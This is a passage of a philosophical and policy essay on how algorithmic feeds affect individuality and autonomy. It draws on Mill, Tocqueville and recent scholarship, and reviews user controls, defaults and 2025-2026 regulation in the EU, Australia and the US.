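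Users can contest a feed together when a change is visible and affects everyone in the same way. In July 2022 Instagram tested a full-screen feed with more videos from strangers. A photographer's plea to "make Instagram Instagram again" spread across the platform, Kim Kardashian and Kylie Jenner reposted it, and within days the company had withdrawn the test and cut back its recommendations. Most changes in ranking, however, are not visible and do not affect everyone in the same way. When X changes the weights in its formula, users have no new screen to point to.

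### When nobody intends the influence

Many critics say that feeds manipulate people. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting their weaknesses. Suppose a friend wants Ruth to come to a concert. If he tells her that the band is good, he is persuading her. If he threatens to get her sacked, he is coercing her. In both cases she knows what he is doing. If he waits until she is lonely and then casually mentions that everybody else is going, she may buy a ticket without understanding why, and he has manipulated her. Lying about who will be on stage would also be manipulation, because Susser and colleagues treat deception as a kind of manipulation.

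They argue that this harms a person even when it is for her own good. If a bad habit she had fought all her life suddenly disappeared, she would be glad, but also confused and suspicious, because she would no longer understand her own behaviour. Mill would probably have agreed, since he thought it mattered how people come to live as they do.

Michael Klenk and Jeff Hancock replied in *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019) that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who says that online manipulation takes away people's autonomy has to test that claim. They have a point about evidence, because a hidden influence may fail or may push someone towards something she had already decided to do.

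Pressure from a majority doesn't fit the definition, because it is rarely hidden from the people who feel it. Pressure from a feed doesn't fit easily either, because it is hard to say who intends it. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, imagines Alice, who scrolls through photographs of her friends at parties and grows unhappy about her evenings at home. Then she sees an advertisement for concert tickets and buys two for a band she only vaguely likes. The system had learned that people like Alice click on such advertisements after seeing such photographs.

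Graff considers whether the manipulator is the company, its employees or the software. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can have intentions, and a company controls its public statements too carefully for them to reveal much. Perhaps none of its employees foresaw what would happen to Alice. Whether the software has intentions is even more controversial.

But the word "manipulation" would cover too much if it needed no intention. If Alice's friend Brandon happens to invite her to the concert while she is feeling low, she may decide just as badly, but he has done nothing wrong. Graff discusses a proposal by Jessica Pepp and colleagues that separates the two cases by why the influence occurred. Brandon would have invited Alice whatever her mood, whereas the advertisement appeared because advertisements like it work on people in her position. Graff thinks this approach is broadly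 right, but that with complex software the explanation is often impossible to find.

He suggests treating the problem as negligence instead. On his view, influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and whoever exercises it could refrain. Similarly, a housing company is to blame if a building it neglected collapses on its tenants, whatever the company intended.

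For Graff, autonomy requires that people can act for good reasons and that those reasons fit their own commitments and plans. Alice had decided to spend her evenings learning French. Going to one concert instead isn't a bad idea and makes little difference. But if her feed shows her such suggestions when she is in the same mood most nights, she will never learn French, and may eventually stop thinking of herself as someone who cares about languages. She would have had a reason for each choice, but the reasons wouldn't really have been hers.

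He adds that social media make popularity and status especially prominent as reasons for choosing things. Trying a television series because many people like it is sensible, but someone who chooses most things that way may end up with a life she feels no connection to. In this way, a feed can restore the majority pressure it seemed to replace.

Graff's account explains what might be wrong with Ruth's ballads better than the manipulation view does, since nobody has tricked her. Its weak point is the evidence. He compares feeds to asbestos, because we can know that a man was put at risk without proving that asbestos caused his cancer. But researchers had shown that asbestos causes cancer in general. Graff says his examples are illustrative and leaves a fuller review of the evidence to later work. The closest thing to such evidence is the finding that many people use apps more than they want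 to, which shows that feeds can interfere with one commitment, the plan to use them less.

The woman from the insular community may have a coherent life plan that her leaders chose for her. A feed that tempts her away from it would make her life less coherent but might make it more her own. Graff sees part of this problem. He rejects theories like Frankfurt's because a wife brought up to put her husband's wishes first could pass their test. His first condition could therefore count against the plan that his second condition protects, and he doesn't say which should take priority.

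Treating influence as negligence shows a difference between a feed and a majority. Nobody intends the loneliness of the author Tocqueville describes. Each person who avoids him does very little, and no one person could have ended it by behaving better. A company that runs a feed can change what it predicts and rewards, so we can hold it responsible even if nobody meant any harm.

### Which of Mill's assumptions survive

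Blasi asks whether Mill's defence of free discussion still works when people form their opinions online. He thinks Mill was right to worry about private power as well as the law, and that platforms make this worry more urgent. But Mill had in mind a public that enforced its customary views and stifled new ones. According to Blasi, the companies that now decide what people see instead select for clicks, not for accuracy, expertise or an appreciation of complexity. Publishers also wanted to make money, but he thinks this conflicted much less with helping readers understand things.

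Mill assumed that discussion would expose errors because people would hear opposing views from those who believed them. Blasi doubts that this happens as often now, since audiences can more easily avoid whatever challenges them. The experiments on political feeds suggest that exposure to opposing views may not be enough to expose errors. Mill also wanted people to listen with an open mind, and a feed cannot measure or produce open-mindedness.

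Blasi still concludes that *On Liberty* isn't obsolete, mainly because Mill defended free discussion by its results. If Mill had rested the case entirely on the value of people forming their own opinions, evidence that their opinions had become less independent would weaken it. Because he rested it on what free discussion does for society, Blasi can treat that loss as one harm to weigh against better access to information and new voices. Other scholars, such as Alan Ryan, think that Mill valued individual freedom as part of happiness and not only as a means to it.

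Even if Blasi is right about free speech, his argument is less comforting about individuality, because he allows that people's opinions may have become less their own and claims only that society may gain enough to make up for it. He also relies on people of strong, independent character to resist being swayed by whoever posts most, and cites Mill's chapter on individuality in support. If feeds weaken the habit of choosing, they weaken that defence. Mill was gloomy about the readers of 1836 but still trusted people to improve, though only by using their own judgment.

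## What protects individuality, and how well does it work?

Mill and Tocqueville thought even people of strong character would need help to resist society. Tocqueville recommended institutions that bring people together and give them practice in running their own affairs, and Mill proposed a rule about when society may interfere with a person. Both were thinking of majorities and governments. Most safeguards now proposed against algorithmic feeds are user settings or laws about how companies design their products.

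### Associations, towns, newspapers and courts

A nobleman could once defy a king because he had land, money and followers. Citizens of a democracy are individually weak, so Tocqueville thought they had to learn to act together. He came to see freedom of association as a necessary guarantee against the tyranny of the majority. An author who belongs to a society of 500 people who have publicly taken his side is less likely to end up alone.

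Associations also helped against soft despotism. When Tocqueville first heard that 100,000 Americans had publicly promised not to drink spirits, he thought it was a joke. Then he considered that in France each of them would have written separately to the government, asking it to watch the taverns.

This remedy still works where people stay on an app because their friends are there. The students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok could have made a pact to leave together. Some American parents sign a pact called Wait Until 8th, promising not to give their child a smartphone until about age 14. The promise takes effect only when ten families in the same school year have signed, so nobody has to go first. But a pact can also create a new majority, and families who don't sign may feel its disapproval.

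Associations are less useful against hidden changes in how a feed ranks posts.

Tocqueville also valued local self-government, because small matters draw people into public life. A man who ignores the affairs of the state will turn up to discuss a road that is to cross his land, and in doing so he learns to deal with his neighbours. Facebook tried something similar between 2009 and 2012, when it let users vote on changes to its rules. The result bound the company only if at least 30 per cent of users took part. In the last vote, about 670,000 of a billion users voted. Some 88 per cent of them opposed the changes, which included an end to voting, but turnout was too low to bind Facebook, and it went ahead. A vote on a platform's rules lacks the small numbers and local stakes that Tocqueville's remedy depends on.

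Tocqueville thought newspapers protected people in two ways. People wronged by the majority could appeal to the whole nation, and scattered people who shared an opinion could find one another. Only a newspaper, he wrote, could "drop the same thought into a thousand minds at the same moment". A feed finds like-minded people better than any newspaper did, but it sends each of them something different. Bassan, in *Algorithmic Personalization Features and Democratic Values*, argues that regulators have overlooked this loss of shared content. When a message goes only to people likely to welcome it, those who would have objected never learn that it exists. Bassan suggests creating separate spaces for public discussion. The loss may be smaller than this implies, since Bassan also cites a study in which five organisations received 69 per cent of all news recommendations. But two readers of the same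 newspaper's website may still see different stories.

Courts are the last resort for protecting individuality, because a judge has to consider a person's complaint however unimportant that person is. But the person must have suffered an injury, and it isn't clear that a music feed injures a listener by playing too many ballads.

### What Mill would allow

Mill held that society may coerce adults only to prevent harm to others. This rule protects an eccentric from neighbours who want to reform him, but it does little against algorithmic feeds, which don't coerce anybody. Mill also praised eccentrics, but that helps little if feeds hide them from everyone else.

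In *On Liberty*, Mill opposed prohibition. He also opposed limiting the number of beerhouses to reduce temptation, which he thought treated working people like children. But he noticed that sellers of drink have an interest in drunkenness because they profit from it. He called this interest "a real evil" and said it justified restrictions on sellers that would otherwise violate their liberty.

A company that earns more when people watch longer than they meant to also has an interest in encouraging excess. By Mill's reasoning, a government may stop it from doing so, but may not stop an adult from watching until two in the morning. This line is hard to draw in practice. A ban on autoplay, for example, restricts the company but also takes a convenience away from viewers who like it.

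### Settings that few people change

The mildest safeguard is to ask people what they want. Brown proposes that feeds survey their users and rank posts by the answers as well as by clicks. A more ambitious version is a recommender that people can talk to, for example to ask for fewer celebrity videos. Nick Schuster and Seth Lazar imagine an AI assistant that finds what a person wants so that she doesn't have to visit the platforms. Mill thought a perfect adviser would leave people without practice in choosing. An assistant that always guessed correctly would be such an adviser, so one that kept asking people what they wanted would fit his ideal better.

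Existing controls on recommendations don't always work. *Does This Button Work?* (2022), a study of 22,722 YouTube users by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, compared what people saw after rejecting a video with what they would have seen otherwise. The "dislike" button prevented 12 per cent of similar recommendations, "not interested" 11 per cent and "don't recommend channel" 43 per cent. YouTube replied that it doesn't let these buttons remove whole topics or viewpoints because that could create echo chambers. That is a reasonable aim, but most people who press "not interested" probably expect it to do more.

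Most users also leave such settings alone:

- Twitter said in 2016 that about 2 per cent of users had opted out of its new ranked timeline.
- Snap's chief executive told the US Senate in 2024 that about 400,000 of its 20 million American teenage users had accounts linked to its parental controls, which is also 2 per cent.
- TikTok gave teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes a day, which they could pass by entering a code. Internal documents that became public in a Kentucky lawsuit put the effect at about a minute and a half, from 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

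Time limits worked better in the American experiment, where people set their own and most couldn't override them immediately, than on TikTok, where teenagers could dismiss the limit whenever they reached it.

Brown points out that the evidence of low take-up covers only today's controls, and that people might use better ones. He may be right, but better controls would also have to overcome people's habit of ignoring controls.

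He also wants feeds to explain their recommendations. Your partner's advice to take a new job is more useful if she adds that it would halve your commute. Similarly, Farah might not have withdrawn from her family if she had known that her feed was responding to her address. An explanation like "Because users like you watched this" wouldn't have helped her, since she needed to know how those users were like her.

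That may be hard to provide. The numbers X uses to represent a person have no names, so nobody can say in plain words what they measure. Some systems produce explanations afterwards that do not show how the underlying model works. Such an explanation could mislead Farah more than silence did, because she would have less reason to doubt it.

A third proposal is to let outsiders rank the posts. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama suggests *middleware*, services that people could plug into their social media accounts, such as a filter through which a group of universities vouches for the reliability of sources. This partly exists already. On the social network Bluesky, anyone can build a feed for others to use, and the researchers who moved hostile posts up and down on X did so with a browser extension, without the company's help. The legal scholar Daphne Keller, who is sympathetic to the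 idea, has asked who would pay for such services and whether they should see the private posts of a user's friends. Middleware would give people a choice of guides, which citizens under soft despotism lack, but they could choose the guides that flatter them most.

### A feed without profiling

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the analysis of personal data to predict what someone likes.

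People who choose a feed without profiling may not be able to keep it. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram switched such users back to the profiled feed. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the choice easy to find and to respect it. Meta said it would appeal. Even if the choice lasts, it may disappoint those who want it, since the chronological feed in the 2020 experiments showed people more posts from untrustworthy sources.

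Because few people change their settings, the default matters more than the choice of settings on offer. Suppose that 60 of 100 viewers would, on reflection, prefer no autoplay, the other 40 like it, and one in ten of those with the wrong setting changes it. If autoplay starts on, six people turn it off, and 46 of the 100 end up with the setting they prefer. If it starts off, four people turn it on, and 64 do. If 60 viewers liked autoplay instead, starting with it on would suit more people, so no default is right for every feature.

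A company that gains from autoplay also has a reason to hide the switch if the feature starts on. If autoplay is off by default, the company will want everyone to know where the switch is, so viewers who want autoplay will probably find it. This is a good argument for having such features off by default, as long as companies aren't allowed to pester people until they give in.

### The law in December 2026

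| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Main effect on feeds |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | In force | Large platforms must offer a feed without profiling and reduce serious risks from their design |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed in September 2026 | No social media under 13, limited accounts until 15 |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed in November 2026 | Users can switch off addictive features |
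| Australian minimum age | In force since December 2025 | Platforms must try to keep under-16s from holding accounts |
| US lawsuits | First jury verdicts in March 2026 | Damages for harmful design |

The European Commission has begun to treat addictive design as a breach of the Digital Services Act, which it enforces against the largest platforms. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the first such finding, made in February, that TikTok's endless scrolling could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". In July the Commission reached similar conclusions about autoplay and endless scrolling on Facebook and Instagram. These findings were preliminary, and a company can contest them before the Commission decides, although headlines such as Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram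 dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) make them sound like orders.

In November, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, TikTok's recommender drew people into "rabbit holes" by showing them more of whatever they had responded to, including videos about sadness and body image. The Commission objected to the harm to mental health, so it would presumably not object to a feed that narrowed what someone watched to harmless videos, such as cookery.

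The Digital Fairness Act would go further. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, observe that the proposal and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The proposal covers features such as autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for using an app every day, and some kinds of interaction with AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that users must be able to disable features if companies designed them to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably have foreseen that they would. Regulators would therefore not have to prove intent, which is close to Graff's proposal to treat harmful influence as negligence.

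The proposal would also cover users of a feed, who usually buy nothing from it. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that merely continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision", so consumer law would apply to a person who only scrolls.

Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, thinks an off switch for addictive features isn't enough. Her *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) reports that the Commission considered turning them off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer's experience. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, which companies made so tiresome that people blamed the privacy law behind them. She also notes that 58 per cent of those who wanted EU action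 on addictive design in the Commission's consultation preferred to opt in to such features. According to Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs*, 72 per cent of all respondents wanted new binding rules. Respondents chose to take part, and the 58 per cent had already said they wanted action, so neither figure is a good guide to what most Europeans want. Her argument about defaults is stronger because it is based on how people and companies behave.

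The proposal's protection of vulnerable people also has a gap. It recognises that anyone can become vulnerable, but only through a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", as quoted in the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Alice, who bought concert tickets because she was unhappy about an evening at home, would be unlikely to qualify. Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after they came into force.

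Australia has acted faster. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. Companies can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no fines. In January 2026 the government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Many teenagers had several accounts and some got round the checks, so the figure doesn't show how many stopped using the platforms, or what those who stopped did with their time. Britain has also announced a ban for under-16s (LaCasse, *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*).

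In the United States, juries have acted before Congress. A 1996 law generally protects platforms from liability for what users post, so lawyers have sued over features such as endless scrolling instead. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube were negligent in designing their products, and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had used them since childhood. A New Mexico jury had just ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety. Meta said it would appeal. Danaher worries that no single decision by a feed is serious enough to take to court, but the plaintiffs avoided this problem by challenging the whole design. Such lawsuits work only for people who can show serious harm.

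### Does protection become the caring power?

Tocqueville feared a government that covers society with small, complicated rules until people stop running their own lives. The Digital Fairness Act has nearly twenty new obligations on matters such as loot boxes and pop-ups, and officials could add to its list of banned designs without passing a new law. Like the rules Tocqueville described, each of the Act's rules is mild and most are sensible.

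Defenders reply that companies already arrange people's choices. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue in *Digital Fairness Act* that manipulative and addictive designs can systematically undermine users' autonomy, and that these designs follow predictably from a business model built on engagement. If so, a government that does nothing leaves companies to guide people's choices.

This reply is strongest for rules that bind companies but let users decide. An off switch for autoplay helps a viewer act on a wish she already has, and she can otherwise ignore it. Starting with autoplay off steers her a little, but so does starting with it on, and she can reverse either. Banning it for every adult would replace her judgment with an official's.

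Even then, officials have to decide which features are addictive. The Commission estimates that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. Nobody can calculate that figure without making assumptions about which hours people regret, because viewing records can't show this.

Mill's objection to paternalism doesn't apply to children, because he limited his principle to people "in the maturity of their faculties". This leaves open which protections would prepare them for adult choices. Xinhua's *EU proposes social media ban for children under 13* (2026) reports that the proposed KIDS Act would allow children between 13 and 15 only limited accounts, set up through a parent's account, for up to an hour a day. Platforms would also have to restrict endless scrolling and night-time notifications for minors. Tocqueville expected parents to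 prepare children for adulthood. By that standard, an account whose limits parents gradually loosen looks better than Australia's rule, under which a teenager can go from no accounts to unlimited use on her sixteenth birthday. But a time limit that somebody else sets and enforces gives a teenager little practice in stopping by herself.

Mill also applied his exemption to whole societies that he considered backward, and he worked for the East India Company, which ruled much of India. Anyone who decides that a group is too immature to choose should have to show that it is, and the evidence about fifteen-year-olds is disputed.

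A social media ban can also cut off the children who most need to see other ways of living. The Australian Human Rights Commission warned in 2024 that social media can be a lifeline for children who are isolated or belong to marginalised groups. A child in an insular religious community might lose the only place where she would encounter different ideas about how to live. Limits on how feeds work would address overuse without taking away her access.

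Age limits for children affect adults too, because a platform can't enforce them without checking adults' ages. Someone who writes under a false name because he fears his neighbours may not want to prove who he is. The European Commission says its age-checking app need not retain identity documents or biometric data. If that is true and dissenters believe it, it answers much of the objection.

Some opponents argue that rules about feeds restrict speech. In Australia two fifteen-year-olds asked the High Court to strike down the age limit, saying it burdens political communication. In the United States NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, has challenged state laws by arguing that choosing which posts to show is a form of expression, like editing a newspaper. In 2024 the Supreme Court largely accepted the comparison for feeds that apply a platform's own content standards,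 but it expressly declined to rule on feeds that respond only to how users behave. In 2025 a federal appeals court left in place most of a California law that bars "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents.

A newspaper editor who picks a front page is telling readers what she thinks is important, but a company that ranks posts by predicted clicks may have no such message. If the company defends its feed by saying that it only shows users what they respond to, it weakens its claim to be an editor.
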